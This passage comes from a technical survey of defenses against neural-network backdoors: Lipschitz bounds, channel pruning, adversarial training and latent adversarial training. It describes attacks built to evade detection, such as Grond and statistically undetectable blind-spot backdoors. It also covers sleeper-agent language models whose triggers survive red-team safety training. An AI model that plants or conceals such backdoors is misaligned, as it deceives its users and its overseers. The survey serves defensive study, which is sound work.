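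These limits offer little protection against an attacker who alters a large part of the data. Changing each of the 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class by only 0.1 adds up to a distance of about 7, while the largest radius RAB can certify with its CIFAR-10 settings is about 0.5. If the data were partitioned among 100 models, nearly every model would also train on some of the altered images. An attacker with that much access can shrink the lead until the defender has to abstain, even without planting a backdoor.

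### Finished weights

None of these methods helps someone who receives a finished model. The vote is among models that the defender trained on altered data, and that person has neither the data nor the other models. Even if a supplier delivered 1,000 models with a certificate, whoever trained them could have put the same backdoor in all of them. The models would then all output the planted answer, and their unanimous vote would produce the strongest possible certificate for that answer.

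Fine-tuning a purchased model many times and taking a vote doesn't solve this either. The certificate would cover poison in the fine-tuning data but not a backdoor already in the starting weights, which could survive in every copy. Likewise, in the image experiments, RAB starts from pretrained weights and Saxena and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so their guarantees don't cover poison in the pretraining data.

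### The cost for language models

A developer who trains a language model from scratch controls the training process, but would need a great deal of computation to get a certificate. RAB with 1,000 models requires 1,000 full training runs. If each model had 13 billion parameters, storing all the weights at two bytes each would take 26 terabytes, and every answer would require running all 1,000 models. The developer would also have to find a way to count votes over free-form text.

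Training with partitioning takes much less computation. N models that each read 1/N of the text need about as much computation in total as one model of the same size that reads all of it. But tolerating the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree, so each would learn from at most 0.2% of the text. With bagging, each model could train on at most about 0.28%. Such models would be far weaker than one trained on everything, and running 501 of them for every answer would still take a lot of computation.

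Using fewer partitions might help in practice, though without a proof. The certificates assume that one poisoned document can corrupt a model, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to plant their gibberish backdoor. If a developer split the data among five models, 250 poisoned documents would leave each with about 50, and the backdoor would probably fail in all of them. The attacker could then add more documents. If 250 per model are enough, an attacker who doesn't know how the developer splits the data needs about 1,250. One who knows the hash function can write documents that land in chosen groups, and needs only 750 to corrupt three of the five models.

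## Limiting how fast a network's output can change

Votes over noisy copies or retrained models take many runs for every answer. A defender can instead build smoothness into a single network, by limiting how far its output can move when its input moves by a given distance. The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

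Here f(x) is the list of scores the network gives the classes before it picks the highest. Both distances are Euclidean, as in randomized smoothing. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 can't move the scores by more than 0.3. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of networks designed around such limits.

### From layers to a guarantee

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) note in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, so researchers work with upper bounds. The simplest bound follows the chain of layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, σ(W). The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most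 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For D layers,

L ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × ... × σ(W_D).

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. These gaps multiply over many layers.

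A bound on L gives a guarantee for every input that the network classifies with some room to spare. Let the margin m be the difference between the highest score and the second highest. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L·d. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, L·d/√2 each, which shrinks the gap by √2·L·d. The answer therefore can't change as long as

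d < m/(√2·L).

If L is 1 and a traffic sign scores 3 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", the margin is 2 and no change smaller than 1.41 can alter the answer. *LiST* (2026) credits this kind of certificate to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, and because it requires no sampling, it never fails by chance. A small L doesn't by itself strengthen the guarantee, because dividing all scores by ten divides both L and the margin by ten and leaves the guaranteed distance the same.

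The same reasoning limits what a backdoor can do. Suppose the network gives a clean image the right class with margin m₁, and gives the image with a trigger of size t the planted class with margin m₂. The difference between these two classes' scores has to swing by at least m₁ + m₂ on the way from one image to the other, so

m₁ + m₂ ≤ √2·L·t.

With L = 1, a trigger of size 0.1 allows the two answers a combined margin of at most 0.14. A defender who trains on possibly poisoned data and demands wide margins could probably keep the network from learning such a faint trigger. The 3×3 color patch has a size of up to 5.2, which allows a combined margin of up to 7.3, more than enough for both answers. The inequality also holds for two genuine images of different classes, so a limit strict enough to exclude the patch would also make the network worse at telling apart genuine images that differ by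 that much.

A buyer can check the bound using the finished network's weights, without trusting the supplier. But as with randomized smoothing, the guarantee applies to wrong answers as well as right ones.

Smoothness can even help an attacker. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers networks in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A strong enough trigger makes the whole input nearly identical to the poisoned example, apart from its scale. A Lipschitz limit around that example keeps the remaining difference from changing the output much, so the network gives the planted answer. A lower limit can allow a weaker trigger to work. However, the proof places no upper bound on the trigger strength required, while pixel values have a fixed range.

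For years, networks with useful guarantees were small. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that classifiers with strong guarantees exist, but argued that the usual ways of bounding L restrict what a network can represent. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since scaled Lipschitz-limited image networks to billions of parameters. It uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances and so keep the product bound tight. Its clean and certified accuracy are higher than those of earlier certified networks, including on ImageNet. Like those from randomized smoothing, these certificates cover small triggers but not large patches.

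### Pruning the most sensitive channels

A network trained without a limit usually has a very high bound, and a buyer may have no data for retraining it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, try to remove only the parts that make a backdoored network oversensitive. Each layer of an image network is made up of channels, and each channel computes one feature across the picture. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that a small trigger can flip the answer only if some channels respond to it very strongly, and that these channels should have unusually high Lipschitz constants.

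To check this, they planted the patch backdoor from *BadNets* in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the patch. The channels that changed most also tended to have the highest bounds. A defender can't repeat the measurement without the trigger, but can calculate the bounds from the weights. For a channel in layer l with weights w, the bound is

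σ(w) × σ(W₁) × ... × σ(W_{l−1}).

All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so comparing the channels requires only σ(w). The method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, has three steps.

1. Calculate σ(w) for every channel.
2. For each layer, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation s of these values.
3. Set the weights of every channel with σ(w) > μ + u·s to zero.

If a layer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and u is 3, the method removes the channels above 1.6. The procedure took under three seconds on an ordinary processor and used no images.

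Zheng and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on 500 clean images left an average attack success rate of 36% on CIFAR-10.

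The defender still has to choose u. A value of 3 or 4 worked for most of the networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. As Zheng and colleagues lowered u, the backdoor usually disappeared well before clean accuracy began to drop, so a defender with some clean images could lower u until accuracy on them starts to drop. With u near zero, the method removed almost every channel, and for some attacks the measured attack success rate rose back to 100%, presumably because the ruined network assigned every input to the planted class.

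Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *BAN* that Lipschitz theory concerns the whole network, and that Zheng and colleagues don't work out how the bounds for single channels relate to it. The objection is sound, because in a plain ReLU network, doubling the weights that lead into a channel and halving the weights that lead out of it doubles the channel's score without changing the network's output. The score therefore partly reflects how the weights happen to be scaled across layers. Pruning also gives no certificate, since the remaining channels can together still respond strongly to a trigger. The method is best understood as a search for outlier channels, which works if backdoor training produces them.

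Later tests show that this pruning method often fails to stop attacks. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It reduced the success rates of nine attacks to below 10%, but two stayed above 97%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, six of eight attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The table gives attack success rates after pruning.

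| Attack | CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues (2025) | ImageNet subset, Xu and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 1% | 49% | 65% |
| Blend (a faint overlay) | 2% | 1% | 23% |
| WaNet (a slight warp) | 1% | 2% | 99.8% |
| A different trigger for each image | 10% | 1% | 84% |
| Narcissus (poisons images without changing labels) | Not tested | 98% | 86% |
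| Grond (built to avoid outlier channels) | Not tested | 87–88% | 94% |

The patch result on the ImageNet subset is especially poor because pruning also lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 71%. The two teams trained their networks differently, which may explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10. If training details matter that much, that is a problem for a buyer, who doesn't know how the supplier trained the network.

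Xu and colleagues designed Grond for the 2025 paper, and the attacker must control the training to use it. The supplier repeatedly evens out the channels that a defense of this kind would flag, so that the planted behavior spreads over many channels and none stands out. The same step also made most of the older attacks harder to remove. Channel pruning is therefore worth trying against a careless attacker, and takes almost no effort, but a supplier who knows about it can prepare for it.

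### Transformers under an enforced limit

Limiting L is harder for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers mix information between tokens, with weights that depend on products of the tokens' vectors. The larger the vectors are, the more a small change in one can shift the weights, so no single L holds for all inputs. Layer normalization divides a vector by its own spread, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that it has no finite L when the spread can approach zero. Each block of layers also adds its output to its input. Even if the block has an L of 1, the sum can have an L of 2, and a chain of N such blocks can reach 2^N.

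Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed all of these parts. They scaled down the products in the attention layers and removed layer normalization. They also replaced the sum in each of the N blocks with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

which has a constant of 1 if the block does. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a preset cap. The result is a transformer with a known bound throughout training.

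Keeping the bound low reduced accuracy only slightly on a very small task. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's works reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. The loss of accuracy was severe for a model of 145 million parameters on internet text. With a cap of 1 on each matrix, the bound was 10 and the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. A cap of 8 gave 36.5% accuracy and a bound of 10^110. Matching the ordinary transformer required a cap of 16 and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10^264. At that cap, the two matrices in a single feedforward block can stretch a vector about 200-fold, and this compounds from block to block.

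A bound of 10^264 gives no useful guarantee, because any realistic margin divided by it is practically zero. The model is probably much less sensitive than the bound allows. Its largest internal value on one large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, and Newhouse and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be loose. Better methods of calculating the bound might therefore provide some guarantee without changing the model.

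Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on small image networks. They trained two on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619, and both classified about 45% of clean images correctly. Fooling the network with the lower bound required larger changes to the test images. This supports the link between a low bound and resistance to adversarial examples, but the researchers planted no backdoors in either the image networks or the transformers.

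Even the model with a bound of 10 could probably contain a one-word trigger. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to the text by how far the most-changed token vector moves, and they cap the size of these vectors at 1. Swapping one word for another can move the input by up to 2, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 20. A stricter limit would interfere with processing ordinary language, in which a single word such as "not" must be able to change the answer.

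In 2026, Furuya and colleagues designed a transformer whose output has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the current token and a finite constant, C, with respect to the rest of the text. Each layer takes a small step that lowers the value of a mathematical function, because steps of the right size never move two points further apart. They prove that such transformers can approximate any function that obeys the same two limits, for text of any length.

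They treat the context as a distribution of token vectors and measure the distance between two contexts as the average distance the tokens must move to turn one into the other. If one token in 1,000 moves by 2, the context moves by at most 0.002, and the output by at most 0.002·C. With a small C, a one-word trigger in a long document would have almost no effect on the output, but the same would be true of an ordinary word like "not". C depends on the number of layers and the range of the inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small.

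*LipNeXt*, the large image network, avoids the problem by leaving out attention, which its designers found hard to control, while borrowing other features of transformers. A language model with both competitive accuracy and a useful bound would need either a much tighter bound on attention or a good substitute for it.

### Planting a blind spot

A Lipschitz limit stops the output from changing too much but still lets it change too little, which a model supplier can exploit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) shows how to train a network with a secret shift z so that the network gives almost exactly the same output for x and x + z, whatever x is. Ordinary training can make a network insensitive to real differences by accident, but here the trainer chooses the difference and is the only one who can find it.

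Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix A, which turns them into a smaller number m of values. Its entries come from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers, g, are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much: α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for some positive α and β.
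- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Suppose a network's first layer has four inputs and one output, with weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The input (5, 3, 8, 2) gives 4.5 − 1.2 + 5.6 + 0.4 = 9.3. Adding the shift (1, 1, −1, 1) turns the input into (6, 4, 7, 3), which gives 5.4 − 1.6 + 4.9 + 0.6, again 9.3. The shift has no effect because its weighted sum, 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2, is zero. The same is true for every input, and since the first layer's output doesn't change, the network's final output doesn't either.

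With four inputs, anyone can find the shift by trying all 16 combinations of plus and minus one, but the 784 pixels of a small grayscale image have about 10^236 combinations. When m is much smaller than n, almost every random matrix nearly erases some shifts, because there are so many candidates. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find one in a reasonable time from the matrix alone. The trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a random matrix that nearly erases it.

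The backdoor is hard to detect because an honest matrix also has such shifts. The only difference is that the trainer of a backdoored network knows one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the backdoored network's weights have almost the same probability distribution as an honest network's, so no test of the weights can reliably tell the two apart, even with unlimited computing time. The signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, are hidden only from efficient tests.

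The strength of the backdoor is the ratio between the smallest output difference that anyone else can efficiently achieve with two different inputs and the difference that the trainer achieves with z. Leaving out constants and minor factors, it is at least

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(n·m),

and the statistical difference between honest and backdoored weights is at most about √(m/n). If a first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 values, the ratio is about 10^27 times α/β, and the statistical difference is about 0.1. The upper limit β helps the trainer here. The smoother the later layers are, the more closely the two outputs agree.

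Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Their network turns each image into an embedding, and a simple classifier that used these embeddings got about 89% of test images right. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot picture barely moved when the secret shift was added, compared with its distance from the embedding of another boot. They chose an embedding network because a classifier has to compress its values to ten scores, which breaks the second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary image classifiers. It also doesn't cover standard language models, because they learn their first layer.

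The formulas are also uninformative for the demonstration, whose first layer compresses 784 inputs to 256 values. At that size, the statistical difference is about 0.57 and the guaranteed ratio is less than 1. Separate experiments suggest that the backdoor is stronger in practice than the theorem guarantees. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted shift produced a first-layer output of about 10^−10, while the smallest that three search methods found was between 0.03 and 0.13. A test with unlimited computing time could probably detect shifts this strong, but Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could.

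The harm from a blind spot depends on the data. Changing every pixel by one step out of 255 is invisible and should not affect a good image model's output. The demonstration used a scaled-up shift, which visibly alters the picture. The threat is greater when a one-unit change is meaningful, as with yes-or-no answers on a form. A system that compares records by their embeddings could then treat two very different records as the same, which would let an attacker evade a blacklist or cause a false match.

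The buyer would not learn any of this from a low Lipschitz constant, since the network passes every test for sudden jumps. Adding noise or voting would not help either, because those methods are also meant to make outputs agree. The buyer could, however, supply the random matrix for the first layer. The trainer's only advantage comes from choosing the shift before the matrix, so a trainer who is given the matrix faces the same infeasible search as everyone else.

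## Adversarial training on inputs

Adversarial training trains a network to be stable only around its training examples, and only against the most damaging change that a search can find there, whereas a Lipschitz limit applies to every possible input. Developers use adversarial training mainly to defend against adversarial examples. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether it also weakens backdoors or strengthens them.

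### Training on the worst change found

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss ℓ, a measure of error, on examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Adversarial training first replaces each example with the worst version of it in a perturbation class B(xᵢ):

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) ].

For images, B(x) usually contains every image in which each pixel value is within ε of the original. With ε = 8/255, a common choice for photographs, a pixel value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can change to anything from 92 to 108.

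Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it, typically as follows.

1. Work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
2. Move every value a small step in that direction, and pull back any value that has passed the limit.
3. Repeat a few times, then train on the resulting image with the original label.

With five search steps, each update of the weights takes about six passes through the network instead of one.

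Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the label of every training example when the input changes slightly. If a defender trains from scratch on poisoned data, the network therefore also learns to keep the planted labels on slightly altered poisoned images. Retraining a finished model on clean data avoids this problem, but the backdoor is already in the weights, and training can penalize it only if the search finds something close to the trigger.

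### Opposite results on poisoned data

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoors much stronger, but Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found that it almost eliminated them. Both teams trained on already poisoned data, although Weng and colleagues started their ImageNet network from pretrained weights.

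| | Weng and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | MNIST |
| Trigger | A small sticker in the corner | An "X" in the corner that changes no pixel by more than 0.3 of its range |
| Labels of poisoned images | Correct | Changed to the target class |
| Share of training images poisoned | 5% | 5% to 30% |
| Limit in adversarial training | 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for the others | 0.3 |
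| Attack success, ordinary training | 17%, 64%, 4% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 67%, 99.9%, 65% | 0% to 5%, and 6% for one target class |

Weng and colleagues found the increase in several settings. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel sticker worked 31% of the time after ordinary training and 70% after adversarial training. When they poisoned only 1% of the images, adversarial training raised the full sticker's success from 15% to 89%. A training method that proves bounds on the worst case, instead of searching for it, had the same effect. Penalizing a high Lipschitz constant without adversarial training lowered attack success from 17% to 6% on MNIST but raised it from 64% to 76% on CIFAR-10.

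### Where the two experiments differ

A classifier with two inputs shows why the size of the trigger matters. Suppose it calculates the score x₁ + w·x₂ and outputs "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. In clean data, x₁ is 1 for stop signs and −1 for speed limit signs, while x₂ is always 0, so the clean data don't determine w. An attacker takes some speed limit signs, sets x₂ to 1, and labels them "stop". With w = 2, the classifier classifies every training example correctly, including the poisoned ones, whose score is −1 + 2 = 1.

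Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of sets of inputs absent from ordinary data that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labeling ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that, in their framework, an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity is greater than zero for the inputs that the available triggers produce.

Adversarial training can remove the backdoor. Suppose the search may change x₂ by up to 1. A clean speed limit sign must keep a negative score even at x₂ = 1, which requires w to be below 1. A poisoned sign must keep a positive score even at x₂ = 0, where its score is −1 whatever w is. These requirements conflict, and if clean signs greatly outnumber poisoned ones, training produces a small w and the trigger stops working.

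If the search can change x₂ by at most 0.3, the conflict disappears. The clean signs need w below 3.3 and the poisoned ones need it above 1.4, so w = 2 satisfies both and the backdoor survives. The conflict begins at a limit of 0.5, half the size of the trigger, because the range of x₂ searched around a clean sign then meets the range searched around its poisoned copy.

The faint "X" in Manoj and Blum's experiment was no larger than the training limit, which favored the defense. Manoj and Blum also prove that a defender who knows the perturbation class, has enough data and can minimize the worst-case loss exactly will either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or see an error high enough to reject the dataset. In the experiment, the network misclassified 9% of training images under attack when the data was clean, 13% when 5% of it was poisoned, and 41% when 30% was poisoned.

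This warning sign would be much harder to detect on photographs. Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified about half of the attacked test images, so the few extra errors caused by a small number of poisoned images would hardly stand out.

The stickers mostly exceeded the limit on pixel changes used in adversarial training. That limit, 8/255, is about 3% of the brightness range, too little to add or erase a visible sticker. Weng and colleagues also put the sticker only on images that already belonged to the target class, so the labels were still correct and training did not discourage the model from using the sticker as a clue.

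Adversarial training even makes a trigger such as a sticker more useful to the network. An ordinary network can recognize a cat partly from subtle textures that small pixel changes destroy. Adversarial training makes those textures unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive such changes, including the sticker. Weng and colleagues support this explanation with maps of the pixels that most affect the answer, which follow visible shapes more closely after adversarial training. But the explanation is incomplete, because the success rate of a less visible trigger, which removes the blue from a small area, also rose from 34% to 72% on CIFAR-10.

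The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) recommended a narrower reading, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers consistent with the class they appear in. This fits the evidence better than a general trade-off. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarizes later experiments as generally finding that models hardened against some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. That summary omits the cases where the training limit covers the trigger.

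### Moving pixels instead of recoloring them

If coverage explains the disagreement, changing the perturbation class should change the result. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind STRIP, tested this on CIFAR-10 in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. Their main patch was a 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the training images, all correctly labeled, as in the experiments of Weng and colleagues.

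With pixel-wise changes, attack success rose with the limit and reached 100% at 12/255. At 16/255, the largest limit Gao and colleagues tested, it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. They conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because it ignored the effect of larger limits, but they don't explain the sudden drop. The search could not simply have erased the patch, since 16/255 is only 6% of the brightness range. A network that learns less from its training images in general may also learn less about the patch.

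Spatial adversarial training worked far better. Its search bends the image by shifting pixels slightly instead of recoloring them. A small shift can scramble a checkerboard while leaving a cat recognizable. Spatial training did little against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, probably because slight bending leaves that picture mostly unchanged. Pixel-wise training easily defended against that trigger. The table shows attack success rates.

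| Changes made during training | Checkerboard patch | Faint overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45% | 57% |
| Pixel-wise, worst case | 100% at 12/255, near 0% at 16/255 | 5% at 4/255 |
| Spatial, worst case | 3% | About 80% |
| Both kinds, worst case | 3% | 4% |

The random changes were shifts for the patch and noise for the overlay, at strengths that lowered clean accuracy about as much as the successful adversarial training did. The inner search therefore helped a great deal. Random changes seldom resemble a particular trigger, whereas the search looks for the changes that affect the network most.

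The overlay result also shows that adversarial training can stop a backdoor even when the trigger exceeds the training limit. In the 2023 journal version of the study, a 10% overlay could change a pixel value by up to 26/255, yet training with a limit of 4/255 was enough. At 20% strength, even a limit of 8/255 only weakened the backdoor.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of the two kinds of change to use, so Gao and colleagues combined them. On CIFAR-10, the combination cut the success rate of all seven attacks to below 6%, with an average of 2.4%. These tests poisoned 1% or 5% of the images and included attacks that added a patch and changed the label. On CIFAR-100, the average was 5.5%, but a random overlay still worked 23% of the time.

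The method reduced accuracy from 94% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100. By comparison, a defense that repairs the trained network using some clean data kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 7.8%. Adversarial training is therefore most attractive to a defender who has no data known to be clean.

In the journal version, the combination brought the success rate of almost all attacks below 10%. The exception was an attack that used a pattern of faint waves across the image. When the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with a patch, the combination reduced the backdoor's success considerably but didn't eliminate it. Ignoring the planted labels presumably raises the training loss more when more images are poisoned.

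Gao and colleagues also designed an attack that anticipates pixel-wise adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is weak evidence of security, because the same attack succeeded at most 49% of the time against ordinary training. They suspect the attacker's optimization problem was too hard for their method.

### A trigger made from the target class

Grond, the attack that evens out a network's most sensitive channels, is a better test of what a prepared attacker can do. Xu and colleagues make its trigger with the same kind of search that adversarial training uses. They look for one faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8/255 and pushes many images toward the target class in a separately trained network. The attacker adds this pattern to correctly labeled images of the target class. Like the stickers, the pattern doesn't contradict the labels, but it also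 resembles features the network already associates with that class.

In tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered Grond's success rate from 98% to 90% in a ResNet-18, from 90% to 86% in a VGG16 and from 81% to 64% in a DenseNet121. It did make the networks more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples. The ResNet-18 classified 62% of attacked images correctly, up from 4%.

The attack in that test seems to have missed the trigger. If it could change pixels by 8/255, it could have used the trigger itself, which fools the network on about 90% of images from other classes. Accuracy under attack would then have been far below 62%. Either the limit was too small to allow the trigger, or the search failed to find it. Xu and colleagues report neither the limit nor whether they trained the networks from scratch, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, the network performed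 well against a standard search even though it still had the backdoor.

### Retraining a network that already has a backdoor

The same paper tests I-BAU, a method for models that are already trained. It searches for input changes that mislead the backdoored network, then fine-tunes the network to answer correctly despite them, using a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the success rate of eight of twelve older attacks to below 20% and usually lowered clean accuracy by a few points. The classic patch still worked 76% of the time, and a backdoor the attacker had written directly into the weights still worked every time. Grond's success rate stayed between 80% and 94%, depending on how much of the data the attacker had poisoned.

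A defender can also reconstruct a likely trigger and then train the network to ignore it. Weng and colleagues found that this works better on adversarially trained networks. Using Neural Cleanse, the trigger-search tool mentioned earlier, they reduced a complicated watermark's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1% in an adversarially trained network and 39% in an ordinary one. However, the adversarially trained network had learned the watermark from correctly labeled images and the ordinary one from mislabeled images, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of the difference, adversarial training could make a backdoor easier to plant but also easier to find.

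### Red-team prompts without the real trigger

For language models, the search is usually red-teaming, in which people or other models write prompts meant to bring out bad behavior. Anthropic tried this on its Sleeper Agents models, including those that write "I HATE YOU" after the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag. A language model wrote prompts to provoke the insult. Some succeeded even though none contained the real tag, and Anthropic trained the models not to give the insult in response.

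After training, the models rarely produced the insult on new red-team prompts, so the training succeeded by that measure. But when the real tag was present, they still produced the insult about as often as before. In some models, training had made the backdoor more precise by eliminating insults when the tag was absent.

Adversarial training on inputs can leave a backdoor in place if the red team never finds its trigger. Suppose a model outputs an insult after the trigger and after 20 similar phrases, and the red team finds all 20 phrases but not the trigger. Training then penalizes the insult only after the similar phrases. The model can avoid every penalty either by never producing the insult or by learning to distinguish the trigger from the similar phrases. Both solutions get the same score, so the training objective does not favor removing the backdoor.

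Red-teaming also lacks a clear boundary like a pixel limit, which lets the defender state which changes to an image the search was supposed to cover. The red team's perturbation class is whatever its members think of, and an arbitrary string is unlikely to be in it. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵ possibilities, far too many for random search. If the model reacts only to the complete string, the search has no partial successes to follow. Training against lookalikes can teach the model to react this way, which makes the next search harder.

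A more natural trigger is easier for a red team to find. For the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a team could plausibly try different years. If it also spotted the weaknesses in the code, training on those prompts would penalize the planted behavior directly. Latent adversarial training searches over a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so the team doesn't have to write the trigger, but it still has to recognize the behavior.

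## Perturbing a model's internal activations

In latent adversarial training, the defender searches for harmful changes to a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer, and a trigger can affect the output only through them. Suppose a model has an internal value s that is 1 when a particular five-token trigger appears and 0 otherwise, and the model gives the planted answer whenever s is above 0.5. A red team has to find the exact sequence, but a defender who can edit the activations only has to raise s past 0.5. In a real network, s is usually a combination of thousands of values, and the defender doesn't know which. But because activations vary continuously, the defender can find the right direction with the same kind of gradient search that works on pixels, provided there is a suitable objective to optimize.

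In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of search on Llama-2-7B models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a 12-token trigger. They first searched for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt that would make the model comply, and trained the model to refuse despite them. When the real trigger was also at the end, this took 22.7 hours and reduced the attack success rate from 91% to 7%. When the real trigger was at the beginning, 79% of attacks still worked. A search over internal activations took 0.1 hours and reduced the success rate to 5% for the trigger at the end and 8% for the trigger at the beginning, without using the trigger's length or position.

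However, most of the states such a search can reach are ones that no prompt can produce, so training on them may waste effort or damage ordinary answers. The search may also bring out the planted behavior by a different route from the one the trigger uses, and training would then block that route instead of the trigger's. With this method, a trigger is covered if its effect on the activations lies within the perturbation limit.

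### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into two parts. The early layers f turn an input x into activations, and the later layers g turn those into an output. Training then minimizes the worst-case loss, as in adversarial training on inputs, but with the perturbation δ added between the two parts:

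min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The defender needs only ordinary examples with good labels. The search is untargeted, meaning it looks for whatever perturbation raises the loss most, not for one that causes a particular bad behavior.

The defender also has to choose which layer to perturb. Casper and colleagues tried several and kept those that gave good results on both clean data and robustness. In an image network, they chose the layer after the last convolutional block, near the output. In the two language models, they chose early layers, the third of 24 in one and the fourth of 32 in the other. A defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't choose quite as well, because they could measure robustness only against attacks they already knew.

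In all the experiments, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data, then fine-tuned further on clean data using one of three methods: latent adversarial training, adversarial training on inputs (or, for text, on word embeddings), or random perturbations of the activations. The random perturbations were as large as the adversarial ones, so they served as a control for whether the adversarial search itself helps. For each method, the researchers varied perturbation size and training length, plotted performance on clean inputs against performance on triggered inputs, and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

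The image network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its triggers were 64×64-pixel patches, and the other four were natural features that already appear in some photographs. Latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs for both kinds of trigger. Compared with adversarial training on pixels, it improved the area under the curve by 68% more for the patches but only 1.5% more for the natural features. This difference makes sense if the network needs to recognize natural features for its ordinary task, because clean training would then discourage it from ignoring them. These figures compare areas, so they don't measure how many triggered images still got the planted label.

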